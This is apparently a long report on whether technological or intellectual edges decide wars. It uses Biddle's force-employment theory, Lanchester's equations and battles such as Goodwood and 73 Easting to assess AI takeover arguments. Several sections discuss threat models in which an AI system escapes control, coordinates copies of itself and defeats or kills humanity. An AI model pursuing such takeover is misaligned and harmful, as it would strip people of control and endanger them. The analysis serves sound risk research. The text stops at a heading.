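# Does a capability edge decide conflicts? Military history and its bearing on AI takeover

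## The claim that a capability edge decides conflicts

A capability edge is an advantage over an opponent in technology, or in the intelligence that produces and directs it. Soldiers, historians and political scientists have long disagreed about how much this matters in war. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because many arguments about its dangers assume that a side with far better technology or thinking will beat everyone else. Wars provide the largest record of what happens when people act on that assumption.

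A capability edge is an advantage in quality, while preponderance is an advantage in the quantity of troops, weapons, money, people or industrial output. An army can have one without the other, as when a small force with modern rifles meets a large one with spears. Resolve, meaning how much a side will endure for its aims, can outweigh both. The political scientist Stephen Biddle notes in *Military Power* (2006) that a weak but resolute state can prevail over a strong but irresolute one. Resolve comes up most often in discussions of asymmetric wars, in which one side has far greater material resources than the other.

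Biddle also surveyed the existing theories of victory and defeat. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted them by the factor they treat as decisive: numerical preponderance, technological superiority, or force employment, meaning the doctrine, tactics and operational methods with which an army uses its forces. Biddle uses "capability" to mean military power itself, the ability to destroy enemy forces and to take or hold ground. A capability edge, as this report uses the term, is only one possible cause of that power.

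### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that an edge guarantees victory. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is an example. The publisher's summary of *Military Power* (2006) describes a similar view as prevailing among scholars and policymakers, that the largest and best-equipped militaries "invariably win", though a publisher promoting a dissenting book has some reason to make the prevailing view sound absolute. The Vietnam War refutes this version of the claim, because the United States had the better weapons and lost.

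A more modest version of the claim is that an edge raises the odds of winning. Vietnam is no more an objection to this than one healthy smoker is to the link between smoking and cancer. Evidence against it would have to show that, across many conflicts, better-equipped sides win no more often than worse-equipped ones of similar size, skill and resolve. Biddle reports that the standard measures of capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips, but those measures mostly count people, output and troops, so the result is stronger evidence against preponderance than against a capability edge.

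The odds version also doesn't specify how large the effect is. It holds whether an edge raises the chance of winning from 50 percent to 55 or to 95. Experts have been poor at judging how much an edge matters. Before the Gulf War of 1991, academics, government analysts and senior officers gave Congress estimates of American losses. By Biddle's account, the closest was more than double the true figure, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were off by a factor of over 200. The forecasters knew about the coalition's advantage in equipment, but in this case they underestimated how lopsided the fighting would be.

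Arguments about AI takeover usually depend on a third version of the claim, in which an edge decides a conflict once it is large enough. On this view, skill, terrain and luck may outweigh a small lead but not an enormous one. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide, an AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of other projects'. Bostrom defines this advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

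The threshold version is hard to test because its defender can explain any defeat by saying the gap was too small. Evidence bears on it only if someone says beforehand how to measure the gap and roughly where the threshold lies. Repeated failures well above that threshold would then count against the claim, as would a success rate that doesn't rise as the gap widens. Similarly, because Bostrom defines the advantage as one sufficient for world domination, it is true by definition that whoever holds it can dominate the world. Whether any actual lead in AI would amount to such an advantage is an open question, and the answer depends on the opponents. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

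Some writers have tried to estimate how large the edge must be. Paul Christiano, in a dissent that Grace printed beside the summary, argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought this estimate too high, since the team might need to match only the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. In this part of the exchange, both assume that the holder of a capability edge must first convert it into greater overall strength. Military history can help settle whether a lead in weapons or planning can win without that conversion.

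*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions, rather than a number, for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence here means an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual improvement, and it would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. This is a better claim than simply saying the gap must be "big enough", because events could show that either condition was not met.

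### What it means to decide a conflict

Deciding a conflict can mean winning its battles, achieving the war's original aims, or keeping control afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a country with excellent drones destroys its neighbour's army in nine days, with almost no losses, and occupies a province for its copper mines. The miners stay at home, engineers need an armed escort to reach the pits, and someone keeps cutting the railway. After six years the occupier's drones are better than when it invaded, but it has spent more on guards than it has earned from copper, and it leaves.

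Real interventions show a similar split. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan separates brute-force aims, which a strong state can achieve by force alone, from aims that need the target's compliance. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, major powers succeeded in 75 percent of interventions with brute-force aims, which lasted 15 months on average. Interventions that needed compliance lasted 36 months on average and achieved the main political objective less than half the time. The Iraq war involved both kinds of aim. The University of Georgia's *Power play* contrasts the quick overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003 with the much harder work of quelling sectarian violence and building support for a new government.

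A later study by Sullivan and Michael Koch covered 126 wars that great powers waged since the Second World War. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reports that overthrowing a government or defending an ally worked almost every time, while attempts to impose a political outcome succeeded in fewer than a third of cases. This was not an experiment, since governments chose their aims, and they may have chosen the hard ones against the harder opponents. But the interveners in both groups were major powers, so a shortage of weapons probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

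The distinction limits what any one body of evidence can show. Biddle's theory covers operations to control territory in conventional land wars and excludes guerrilla and nuclear war. He measures success by casualties, ground and time. A finding that skilled armies beat better-equipped ones would therefore apply to battles, and would not show who governs the territory ten years later.

Definitions of a decisive strategic advantage differ in how much power they require. Bostrom's requires only enough to dominate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter definition, under which the holder must be permanently able to get its way through every instrument of power. They think it is far from clear that AI could give any state that much power. A state could also lose control at home. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of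 AI*, doubt that a state that won an AI race would necessarily remain internally stable.

### Two contenders

A takeover threat model describes how an AI system acting for itself, or a state or group using superior AI, could seize lasting control against the will of others.

Strategists who want the United States to reach superintelligence first, and critics who fear what such a race would provoke, both worry about a state or group that uses AI to dominate its rivals. This is a military question because those rivals have armies and some have nuclear weapons. Researchers who expect humans to lose control of advanced AI worry about a system that pursues its own aims. That question is also military, since people could try to stop the system by force, starting with the servers it runs on. Rendall and colleagues consider both dangers, arguing that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself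 at the top of a world hierarchy, but that the AI might take that place if it escaped control.

Amadori and colleagues call the corresponding views the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine. The two camps disagree about whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence, but they largely agree that it would be strong enough to overwhelm its opponents, so both rely on the threshold version of the claim. Amadori and colleagues contrast them with a replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work but not to let one actor prevail over all others.

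An AI system might not want the same things from victory as a conquering state. A state usually wants the conquered people to work, pay taxes and obey, and Sullivan's major powers did badly at achieving this. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of humanity. Killing people, unlike enslaving them, doesn't require their compliance, so the poor record of occupiers is less reassuring about an AI system that has no use for the population.

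AI systems also have to act as a single side to win a conflict. Grace points out that the instances of one AI program could together outperform all of humanity and still hold no strategic advantage, because different owners control them. In his essay, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems do coordinate against humans.

### Why intelligence is an awkward case

A better rifle is a technological edge, but greater intelligence is harder to classify because it can mean better weapons, better use of existing weapons, or both. The Cold Takes essay lists both among the abilities that Bostrom imagined for a superintelligence: designing weapons that are cheap, quick to build and able to overpower human militaries, and making better plans than any human.

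Karnofsky then argues that AI systems could win through their numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces, although the copies would have no bodies and could not physically hold territory.

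If skill in using forces matters more than the quality of equipment, that would count against a state that relies on superior hardware, but it might favour a contender whose whole advantage lies in planning and judgement. That contender would still have to carry out its plans, and Biddle stresses that many armies fail to adopt the most effective methods because these are complex and politically and socially painful. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even an AI's most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production.

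### The evidence and its weaknesses

Case studies give the most detail, enough for a historian to see whether better guns or something else won a battle. But the conclusion depends on the choice of cases, and a writer who starts from the Gulf War will reach a different view from one who starts from Vietnam. Biddle tries to reduce this problem by picking battles that the rival theories should easily explain.

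Statistics cover many more conflicts, but in less detail. For example, the datasets available to Biddle contained no direct measure of force employment, so he had to rely on proxies. The datasets also suffer from a selection effect, because hopelessly one-sided disputes often end without a war. If a weak state gives way without fighting, the stronger side's edge has decided the dispute, but the case won't appear in any dataset of wars. Win rates may therefore understate what an edge can do. Biddle considers the size of this distortion hard to gauge.

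Simulations, unlike the historical record, can include fights that never happened. An analyst can rerun a battle with one side's sensors removed and everything else unchanged. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about who sees whom and which weapons destroy which targets, and an error in those assumptions will recur in every run.

For AI, the evidence is mostly analogy, often to the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Such an analogy may fail because the contenders differ in a way that affected the outcome. Conquerors needed food, could die of fever and could not be in two places at once. An AI system could copy itself, but it would depend on electricity and on hardware owned by people, at least at first.

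## Biddle's theory: how the use of forces changes what weapons can do

The simplest mathematical account of a capability edge is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. They describe a gunfight in the open and imply that better weapons are a poor substitute for numbers. Biddle's theory concerns armies that have learned not to fight in the open, and it differs from Lanchester's equations on how much weapons matter.

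### Lanchester's square law

Suppose a red force and a green force shoot at each other until one side has no units left, and every unit can see and hit every enemy unit. Each green unit destroys g red units an hour, and each red unit destroys r green ones. If R and G are the numbers still fighting, red loses gG units an hour and green loses rR. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) divides one equation by the other and integrates, which shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive at the start, only green can run out of units, so red must win. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units.

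A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. If 300 red soldiers fight 100 green ones, red's strength is r times 90,000 and green's is g times 10,000, where r and g are how effective each red and green soldier is. Each green soldier must therefore be nine times as effective as a red one for green to draw. If green were outnumbered a hundred to one, its soldiers would have to be 10,000 times as effective.

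A smaller force does better if it can choose how to fight. In one of MacKay's examples, red has twice as many units as green, but green's are three times as effective. Red wins if everyone fights at once. But if green can fight the two halves of red's force one after the other, it wins with the same weapons and has nearly 60 percent of its units left.

Hiding changes the result too. If red knows only that the greens are somewhere in a wood, it has to fire into the whole wood, and the more the greens spread out, the fewer of its shots hit. When both sides fire blindly and are equally spread out, strength rises with numbers rather than with their square, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to draw. MacKay suggests that a tank commander might fire from dispersed and disguised positions, so that the tanks can aim while the enemy has to guess where to shoot.

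He also describes a small, technologically superior force surrounded by so many enemies that it always has a target, while most of those enemies can't use their weapons against it. Such a force can win at least the early stages if its edge is much larger than the ratio of numbers, even if the edge is smaller than the square of that ratio, though it may still lose in the end. How large an edge a small contender needs therefore depends heavily on how the two sides meet.

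A military rule of thumb illustrates how much defenders can gain from their position. In a 1992 RAND Corporation version, which the Dupuy Institute quotes, an attacker who outnumbers the defender three to one loses the same fraction of its forces as the defender, if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. Under the square law, this would mean that each defender was nine times as effective as each attacker, even with the same weapons. But the Dupuy Institute also notes that nobody has found empirical support for the rule.

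### How well the law fits real battles

Lanchester applied his law to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar and intended it for air combat, but analysts later built it into models of land war. The best support for the law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima, a Pacific island that American forces captured in 1945. J. H. Engel fitted the law to the battle in 1954, and Stymfal (2022) writes in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that the law then became the default for estimating losses in large modern battles.

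Stymfal's own fit was almost perfect. According to Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, the square law explained 99 percent of the variation in the data. But a linear law explained 90 percent and a logarithmic one 94 percent, so the battle does little to show which law is right. Many of the Japanese defenders also fought from tunnels and bunkers, contrary to the square law's assumptions, so a close fit to the casualty curve doesn't show that those assumptions were true.

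Lanchester's laws fit other land battles much worse. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) uses daily records of two of the largest battles of the Second World War, and Liang and colleagues cite it as showing that the basic laws are inadequate for Kursk. When Thomas Lucas and John Dinges counted only the troops who fought each day at Kursk, the square law explained 29 percent of the variation and the linear law 62 percent. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (R. D. Fricker, 1998) concludes that neither law fits the Ardennes.

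Christopher Lawrence, director of the Dupuy Institute, lists nine such tests in its *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), and none established the square law for ground combat. All nine used data the institute had developed, so a flaw in its records could affect several of them. The list also leaves out Iwo Jima. MacKay isn't surprised by the poor fit, because few people keep accurate daily records during constant slaughter, and the battles with good records are more likely to have been strings of small engagements.

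At Kursk, the rates at which each side destroyed the other changed over time. Liang and colleagues suggest that the use of terrain and changes in tactics may explain this. Biddle tries to explain those rates, which the square law takes as given.

### The modern system

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) begins with the growth of firepower. Industry gave states mass armies, as well as machine guns and artillery that could destroy such armies. By 1914, moving in a mass across open ground had become suicidal. Weapons improved enormously afterwards, but Biddle thinks this mainly extended the distance at which an exposed soldier could be killed.

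Armies still had to cross that ground to take territory. By 1918 they had converged on a set of methods for doing so, which Biddle calls the modern system. It reduces the share of a force that the enemy can see and hit at any moment. New weapons are therefore much more destructive against armies that haven't adopted it than against armies that have.

Its tactical methods depend on one another. Cover, such as a ditch or a stone wall, stops bullets, and concealment keeps the enemy from knowing where to aim. Dispersion means spreading soldiers out so that one shell hits few of them. But dispersed soldiers can't all hear one officer, so small units have to manoeuvre independently, with sergeants and junior officers choosing their own routes from one piece of cover to the next.

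Suppression means firing at the defenders while the attackers run to cover that would otherwise be too far away. The fire needn't hit anyone, as long as it keeps the defenders' heads down. Combined arms means using infantry, tanks and artillery together so that each protects the others. Tanks can destroy a machine-gun post that would stop infantry, and infantry can clear an anti-tank crew out of a hedge.

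At the operational level, where commanders move whole divisions, attackers can choose where to strike, while defenders have to guard the entire front. Defenders therefore arrange their positions in depth, one behind another for many kilometres, so that breaking the front line doesn't break the defence. They also hold back reserves, which move to the threatened sector while the forward positions slow the attack. Attackers use what Biddle calls differential concentration, holding most of the front thinly to gather a large force at one point. The soldiers in that force still have to disperse and use cover.

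Few of these methods need expensive equipment, but many armies never master them. Some of the obstacles Biddle identifies are political. Defence in depth means letting an invader into the country before stopping him, which is hard to explain to people who live near the border. Forces trained to counterattack can look to neighbours like forces trained to invade. A dictator may also fear young officers who are used to acting without orders.

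Other obstacles are social or bureaucratic. Soldiers divided by class or ethnicity may not trust one another to make independent decisions, and short-term conscripts may leave before they learn the job. Arms manufacturers and military bureaucracies also have reasons to prefer buying equipment to paying for training. An army can therefore know what the modern system requires and still fail to implement it.

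### Why deadlier weapons widen the gap

A hypothetical calculation, much simpler than Biddle's formal model, shows how exposure and firepower combine. An army with all its soldiers in the open loses 100 of them a day. Weapons then become ten times deadlier. If the army changes nothing, it loses 1,000 a day. If it exposes only 5 percent of its soldiers, it loses 50 a day, half as many as before the weapons improved.

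| | Old weapons | Weapons ten times deadlier |
|---|---|---|
| All soldiers exposed | 100 losses a day | 1,000 losses a day |
| 5 percent exposed | 5 losses a day | 50 losses a day |

The difference between the two armies' losses has grown from 95 soldiers a day to 950. This is roughly why Biddle expects real military power to diverge between states that can use the modern system and states that can't. But losses would also rise tenfold for an army already at 5 percent, from 5 a day to 50. To keep losing only 5, it would have to get down to half a percent. Biddle accepts that the methods become more demanding as weapons improve, even though the principles stay the same.

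In Lanchester's equations, lower exposure can also substitute for better weapons. Suppose the 100 greens and 300 reds from the earlier example have identical rifles. If only one green in nine is exposed at any moment, but all of them can still shoot, the two sides draw. Hiding helps the greens as much as rifles nine times as good would. Real soldiers usually have to give up some of their own fire to stay hidden, so this example overstates the benefit, but it shows how a difference in skill could cancel a large difference in technology.

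The value of numbers also depends on exposure. A large army that can't survive under fire may lose its extra soldiers before they affect the battle. For Biddle, numerical superiority can therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how the two sides fight. Estimates of a new weapon's worth likewise depend on how exposed the analyst assumes the enemy will be. The same weapon may seem superb against exposed troops and a waste of money against well-hidden ones.

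### What the formal model takes in and predicts

Biddle also puts his argument into equations, which compare how much ground an attacker gains with the depth of the defence. If the gain is greater, the attacker has broken through; otherwise, the defender has contained the attack. The inputs include the two sides' technology, their relative numbers and several measures of how they use their forces.

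*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015), for example, applied the equations to the August 2008 war, in which Russia defeated Georgia in five days. It used the following inputs.

| Input | How the model measures it | Value for 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Average introduction date of each side's main aircraft and armoured vehicles, converted to a score | Georgia 9.59, Russia 8.18 |
| Theatre width | Length of front the defender has to guard | 250 km |
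| Assault velocity | Distance to the objective, divided by the time from first preparations to planned arrival | About 20 to 60 km a day |
| Exposure | Share of the defender's forward troops open to fire | 50 percent |
| Reserve velocity | How fast the defender's reserves move | 200 km a day |

Assault velocity includes the time spent preparing, so an attacker who scouts carefully and suppresses the defence before moving counts as slow. A slow attack is usually safer for the attackers but gives the defender longer to bring up reserves. Less intuitively, a lower reserve velocity makes a breakthrough harder in the model, presumably because columns moving quickly along roads are easier to see and bomb.

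The model got Georgia wrong. The Russians advanced far faster than the highest speed at which it allowed a breakthrough, and it predicted that the Georgians would contain them unless 95 percent of the forward defenders were exposed. The Russians broke through. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* suggests that the shock of the attack damaged Georgian morale and cohesion. The equations include neither, so they don't account for the possibility that soldiers who are well placed to resist will run away.

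One short war can't refute the theory, and this was an unusually hard case for it. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* treats the war as a fight between two armies that hadn't adopted the modern system, with Russia ahead in numbers and Georgia in technology, and notes that the model has most trouble predicting such fights. But the exercise also shows that the theory is hard to use for forecasting, because a forecaster would need to know beforehand how well an army will hide, which is much harder to measure than how many tanks it has. Nobody had measured how many Georgians were exposed, so the figure of 50 percent was an assumption. At the attack speed that gained the Russians the most ground, lowering that figure by only 10 percent changed the predicted result from a breakthrough to a failure.

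The measure of technology is also crude. It relies on the age of an aircraft's design, which can miss upgrades like those Georgia made to its fighters' avionics and navigation. AI would raise the same problem, since new software can change what an old weapon does without changing the year it entered service.

### General advances and gaps between opponents

Technology can change the conditions of war for everyone, which Biddle calls systemic change, or give one side an advantage over another. According to the Dupuy Institute, writers who emphasise systemic change often argue that machine guns shifted the advantage to defenders in the late nineteenth century and that tanks later shifted it back to attackers. In dyadic theories, which compare two particular opponents, the advantage goes to the side with the better tanks, aircraft or missiles, whether it is attacking or defending.

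A capability edge is dyadic, meaning that it is a difference between two opponents. If both sides acquire the same new missile, war may become deadlier without either gaining an edge. Biddle accepts that the general rise in lethality has been the most important technological fact about the battlefield since 1900, but he denies that it automatically favours attack or defence. He also holds that the effect of a capability edge can be devastating against an exposed opponent and modest against one who fights well.

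The soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy, after whom the Dupuy Institute is named, reached a related conclusion by comparing what armies achieved with what their numbers, weapons and circumstances would predict. He treated the difference as a measure of combat effectiveness. The difference reflects skill, but also luck, morale and any errors in the prediction, so it can't show by itself which methods made an army better.

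Dupuy also found that armies in contact with the enemy advance little faster than they did in the early nineteenth century. A Hoover Institution essay cites his comparison of two advances towards Moscow, in which Napoleon's army moved about 14 kilometres a day in 1812 and Hitler's about 10 in 1941. The German army had tanks and aircraft, but so did the Soviet army. The comparison is therefore better evidence that new technology can cancel out when both sides have it than that a one-sided advantage is worthless.

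According to the same essay, Dupuy thought that opponents could find ways to counter a new technology more quickly and cheaply than its owner could develop and deploy it. If so, a dyadic edge tends to fade. How quickly depends on whether the weaker side survives long enough to learn and can understand what is being done to it. A side with much greater intelligence might keep producing surprises faster than the other side could counter them, though Dupuy's evidence comes entirely from contests between humans.

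### Where the theory applies

Biddle means his theory to cover mid- and high-intensity land warfare, but not guerrilla or nuclear war. High-intensity wars are conventional wars between great powers, while mid-intensity wars include the Arab-Israeli wars and the fighting in the Balkans and Afghanistan. The theory covers air and naval forces where they affect the fight for territory on land.

Biddle measures success by casualties, ground and time, and these measures can conflict. A government might bomb an enemy for months to spare its own troops, or invade at once to end the war sooner. Two governments with identical armies could therefore disagree about how capable those armies are.

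Applied to AI, Biddle's theory is evidence about what would happen if a state with superior AI sent an army to seize its neighbour's territory. It doesn't cover sabotage, cyberattack or persuasion. A contender that could achieve its aims by those means might never have to cross open ground, as the theory assumes an attacker must.

### Objections to the theory

The Dupuy Institute questioned Biddle's sorting of existing theories into only three groups: numbers, technology and force employment. The third group is very broad, covering theories about morale, leadership and experience as well as tactics. Biddle's own variable is narrower and leaves out morale. An army can have excellent doctrine and frightened soldiers, and *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* concluded something similar about Georgia.

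Biddle can reply that the three groups describe other people's theories, and that his own theory combines numbers and technology with force employment instead of choosing among them. That answers the charge that he ignores equipment, but his equations still omit morale. He also still has to show that force employment predicts anything. As the Dupuy Institute notes, Biddle called the record of earlier predictions based on it "poor". He claims that a more precise version will do better, and he tests it against three battles, statistics and a simulation.

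A reader commenting on the institute's article complained that armies can fight well and still lose wars, as Germany did in both world wars. This doesn't contradict Biddle's theory, which is about battles. Still, Germany's skilled armies killed a great many enemy soldiers and took a lot of ground, and coalitions with far greater resources totally defeated Germany both times. A capable AI that won most of its battles could fail in the same way if its enemies could replace their losses and it couldn't.

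A larger dispute is whether new technology might make the modern system obsolete. When the book appeared, many American defence planners believed in a "revolution in military affairs", in which precision missiles and information networks would largely replace the ground battle. A review in the Washington Examiner contrasted Biddle's argument with the Pentagon's plans for forces that would spread out and coordinate through a shared network. In a 2005 roundtable in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, *Evolution or Revolution?* (Horowitz and Rosen, 2005) called the book a major contribution to the analysis of military power, and Biddle wrote a reply to the discussion.

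Biddle thinks these planners mistook gradual change for a revolution. In his view, better sensors and longer-range missiles increased the losses of armies that fight badly, as tanks and aircraft had done before them, but armies still benefit from fighting well. A dispersed army can also use a network to coordinate its own hidden units. He would therefore add new technology to the modern system, but he warns against funding it by cutting the training the system needs.

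Sensors are the most serious challenge to this view, because the modern system depends on staying hidden from the enemy. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) argued that advances in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) sensors since 2004 called for some reassessment of the theory. The drones now watching the front in Ukraine have made this more pressing. If a sensor can detect a soldier's body heat under a tree, the tree no longer provides concealment, although a cellar still might.

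Soldiers can respond with decoys, better camouflage, radio silence and greater dispersion, so one improvement in sensors needn't end the contest. But each response has a drawback. Troops who spend all day in a cellar are safe, but they can't take ground. In the hypothetical army above, if new sensors raised exposure from 5 percent to 50, daily losses would climb from 50 to 500. If weapons became a thousand times deadlier than the original ones, exposure would have to stay below a tenth of 1 percent to keep losses under the original 100 a day. An army that has to eat, move and attack might not manage that, however well trained it was.

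Biddle accepts that such a point could exist. He writes that the modern system would become obsolete if someone built a weapon system that could reliably find and destroy any target on any terrain, though in 2004 he saw no sign of one. The threshold version of the claim about capability edges therefore has a condition that people could check before a war. A contender could also overcome the modern system without finding anyone, by using weapons that destroy everything over a wide area. Nuclear weapons can already do this, but Biddle's theory doesn't cover them.

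## Three battles and a simulation that test the theory

Biddle tested his theory on two battles and one short war. In *Transformation*, a review of *Military Power*, Owens (2006) notes that all three should favour materialist explanations, which rely on the size of the forces or the technology of the time. An explanation that fails under the conditions that suit it best is unlikely to do well elsewhere, so a few cases that are hard for Biddle's theory can count for more than many easy ones. But Biddle didn't choose the cases at random, so they can't show how often skill outweighs equipment.

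### Operation Michael, March 1918

On 21 March 1918 the German army attacked the British Third and Fifth Armies in northern France. Germany had moved divisions west after Russia left the war, which gave it slightly more troops across the whole front and many more at the point of attack. The two sides' equipment was about equally good. The Germans advanced on foot, with light machine guns that were effective at under 100 metres and artillery that couldn't quickly shift to new targets.

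Weapons of this kind had favoured defenders since 1914, even where attackers outnumbered them at the point of attack. The Germans still broke through and advanced about 65 kilometres. Judging by numbers and weapons alone, an observer would have expected them to gain a few kilometres and suffer heavy losses.

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) links the breakthrough to mistakes by the two British armies. They had put too many troops near the front line, where the opening bombardment hit them, and kept too few in reserve. The German assault troops advanced in small groups and went around strongpoints. In Biddle's terms, the attackers used the modern system, which the defenders had only partly learned.

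Germany suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties in the breakthrough but didn't destroy the Allied position, and it lost the war that autumn. Owens's main criticism of the book is a familiar one, that skilled armies can still lose wars. He blames Germany's defeats on bad strategy as well as on Allied resources. Michael is also weak evidence about a capability edge, because the two sides had similar weapons. It is evidence against the belief that the weapons of a period determine whether attackers or defenders win.

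### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

By 1944 tanks and aircraft had supposedly given the advantage back to attackers. On 18 July three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen, in Normandy, after heavy bombers had struck the German positions. The Germans had about 230 tanks there. The British had far more and controlled the air, so they should have broken through.

The British and Canadians gained several kilometres and stopped. By Biddle's figures, they lost 500 tanks, more than twice as many as the defenders had. The Germans had set up their positions in depth, with anti-tank guns hidden in villages and armoured reserves behind them. Much of the British armour crossed open ground ahead of its infantry, so nobody was there to clear out the gun crews.

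Some of the German tanks and guns were also better than those most British crews had. Goodwood is therefore stronger evidence against preponderance than against a capability edge. The failed attack still helped the Allies by keeping German armour in the British sector, and the Americans broke out further west within a week or so. General Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces, later maintained that this had been the purpose.

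### The Gulf War of 1991

The Gulf War is the standard example of a decisive technological lead. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led Coalition assembled 795,000 troops to drive it out. The Coalition had stealth aircraft, precision-guided bombs, satellite navigation and tanks with thermal sights, which detect heat even in darkness and dust. Estimates of the Iraqi force just before the ground war range from 183,000 to 547,000. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study for the US Air Force, put it at 200,000 to 220,000.

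The Coalition had more troops and much better weapons, and it won, as materialist explanations would predict. Biddle asks instead why it lost so few people. It had 240 dead, 148 of them American, or fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its conquests of Poland and France.

Forecasters had expected far heavier losses. Biddle wrote in a 1996 article that even the best forecast was three times the actual figure, but in his later book he put it at about twice.

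The usual explanation was that aircraft had destroyed the Iraqi army, or its will to fight, before the ground attack began on 24 February. The six-week bombing campaign destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the area, 30 percent of its armoured troop carriers and nearly 60 percent of its artillery. But the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, lost under 24 percent of its tanks. Tsukamoto, writing for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, estimates that about 8 percent of the bombs were precision-guided.

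About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. Most of the conscripts at the border surrendered, but the Guard and some of the regular armoured divisions fought back, contrary to the political scientist John Mueller's remark that "the Americans gave a war and no one showed up". Biddle counts at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles in units known to have fought.

If each of those 1,200 vehicles had done as well as an Arab tank in 1967, the Coalition would have lost about 160 armoured vehicles. At the rate the Germans achieved at Goodwood, it would have lost about 2,600. It actually lost about 40. The comparison is rough, because guns, aircraft and infantry destroy tanks too, but the gap is too large for bombing alone to explain.

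Superior tanks don't explain it either. The US Marines mostly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their force. Thinly armoured troop carriers also fought at close range and suffered little. At the Army's National Training Center in California, units with the newest M1A1 tanks usually lost their mock battles to a highly trained resident "enemy" equipped to resemble a force with Soviet-made T-72s.

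The main battles against the Guard were frontal assaults on prepared positions, though many accounts give some of the credit to the Coalition's "left hook", a sweep through the desert around the Iraqi flank. The Coalition did not always outnumber the Iraqis in these assaults. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without a casualty.

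The last rival explanation is that the Iraqis simply fought badly. They did, but the Israelis in 1967 and the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 also faced much less skilled opponents, and both suffered at least ten times the Coalition's loss rate. Biddle admits that skill is hard to measure, so he can't exclude the possibility that the skill gap was widest in 1991. He thinks it more likely that advanced weapons and Iraqi errors multiplied each other's effects.

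### Why the errors were so costly

The battle of 73 Easting, on 26 February, is named after a north-south line on the map because the desert had no landmarks. Three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard. The Strategy Bridge's *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, a participant's account, describes morning fog in which the soldiers could barely see 200 metres, followed by a sandstorm. The weather grounded the regiment's helicopters for more than half the day.

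Captain H. R. McMaster's troop, with nine tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

The Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles marked the tanks' positions for the Americans on the flat plain and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells go through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and off into the distance. A thermal sight can't detect a tank that is properly below ground, and enough solid earth would have stopped a shell from any tank gun of the time.

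The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main position. One word by radio would have been enough, and even without it, an alert commander could have taken the outposts' silence as a warning. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret blew off the tank next to his. In one sector, about 18 minutes passed before the Americans saw any return fire.

American aircraft contributed to this surprise, although they took almost no part in the battle. Iraqi crews had learned from weeks of bombing that vehicles drew attacks and that bunkers were safer. When the first shells landed, many crews apparently took cover from what they thought was an air raid, and their tanks stood empty as the Americans closed in. With a warning, they could have been back in their tanks. The Marines, in their old tanks, also destroyed many empty vehicles.

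The attackers also had to be skilled enough to use these openings. They kept a tight formation through the storm, and 182 of their 215 shots hit. An unskilled army with the same tanks might have arrived piecemeal or missed its targets.

### Rerunning 73 Easting

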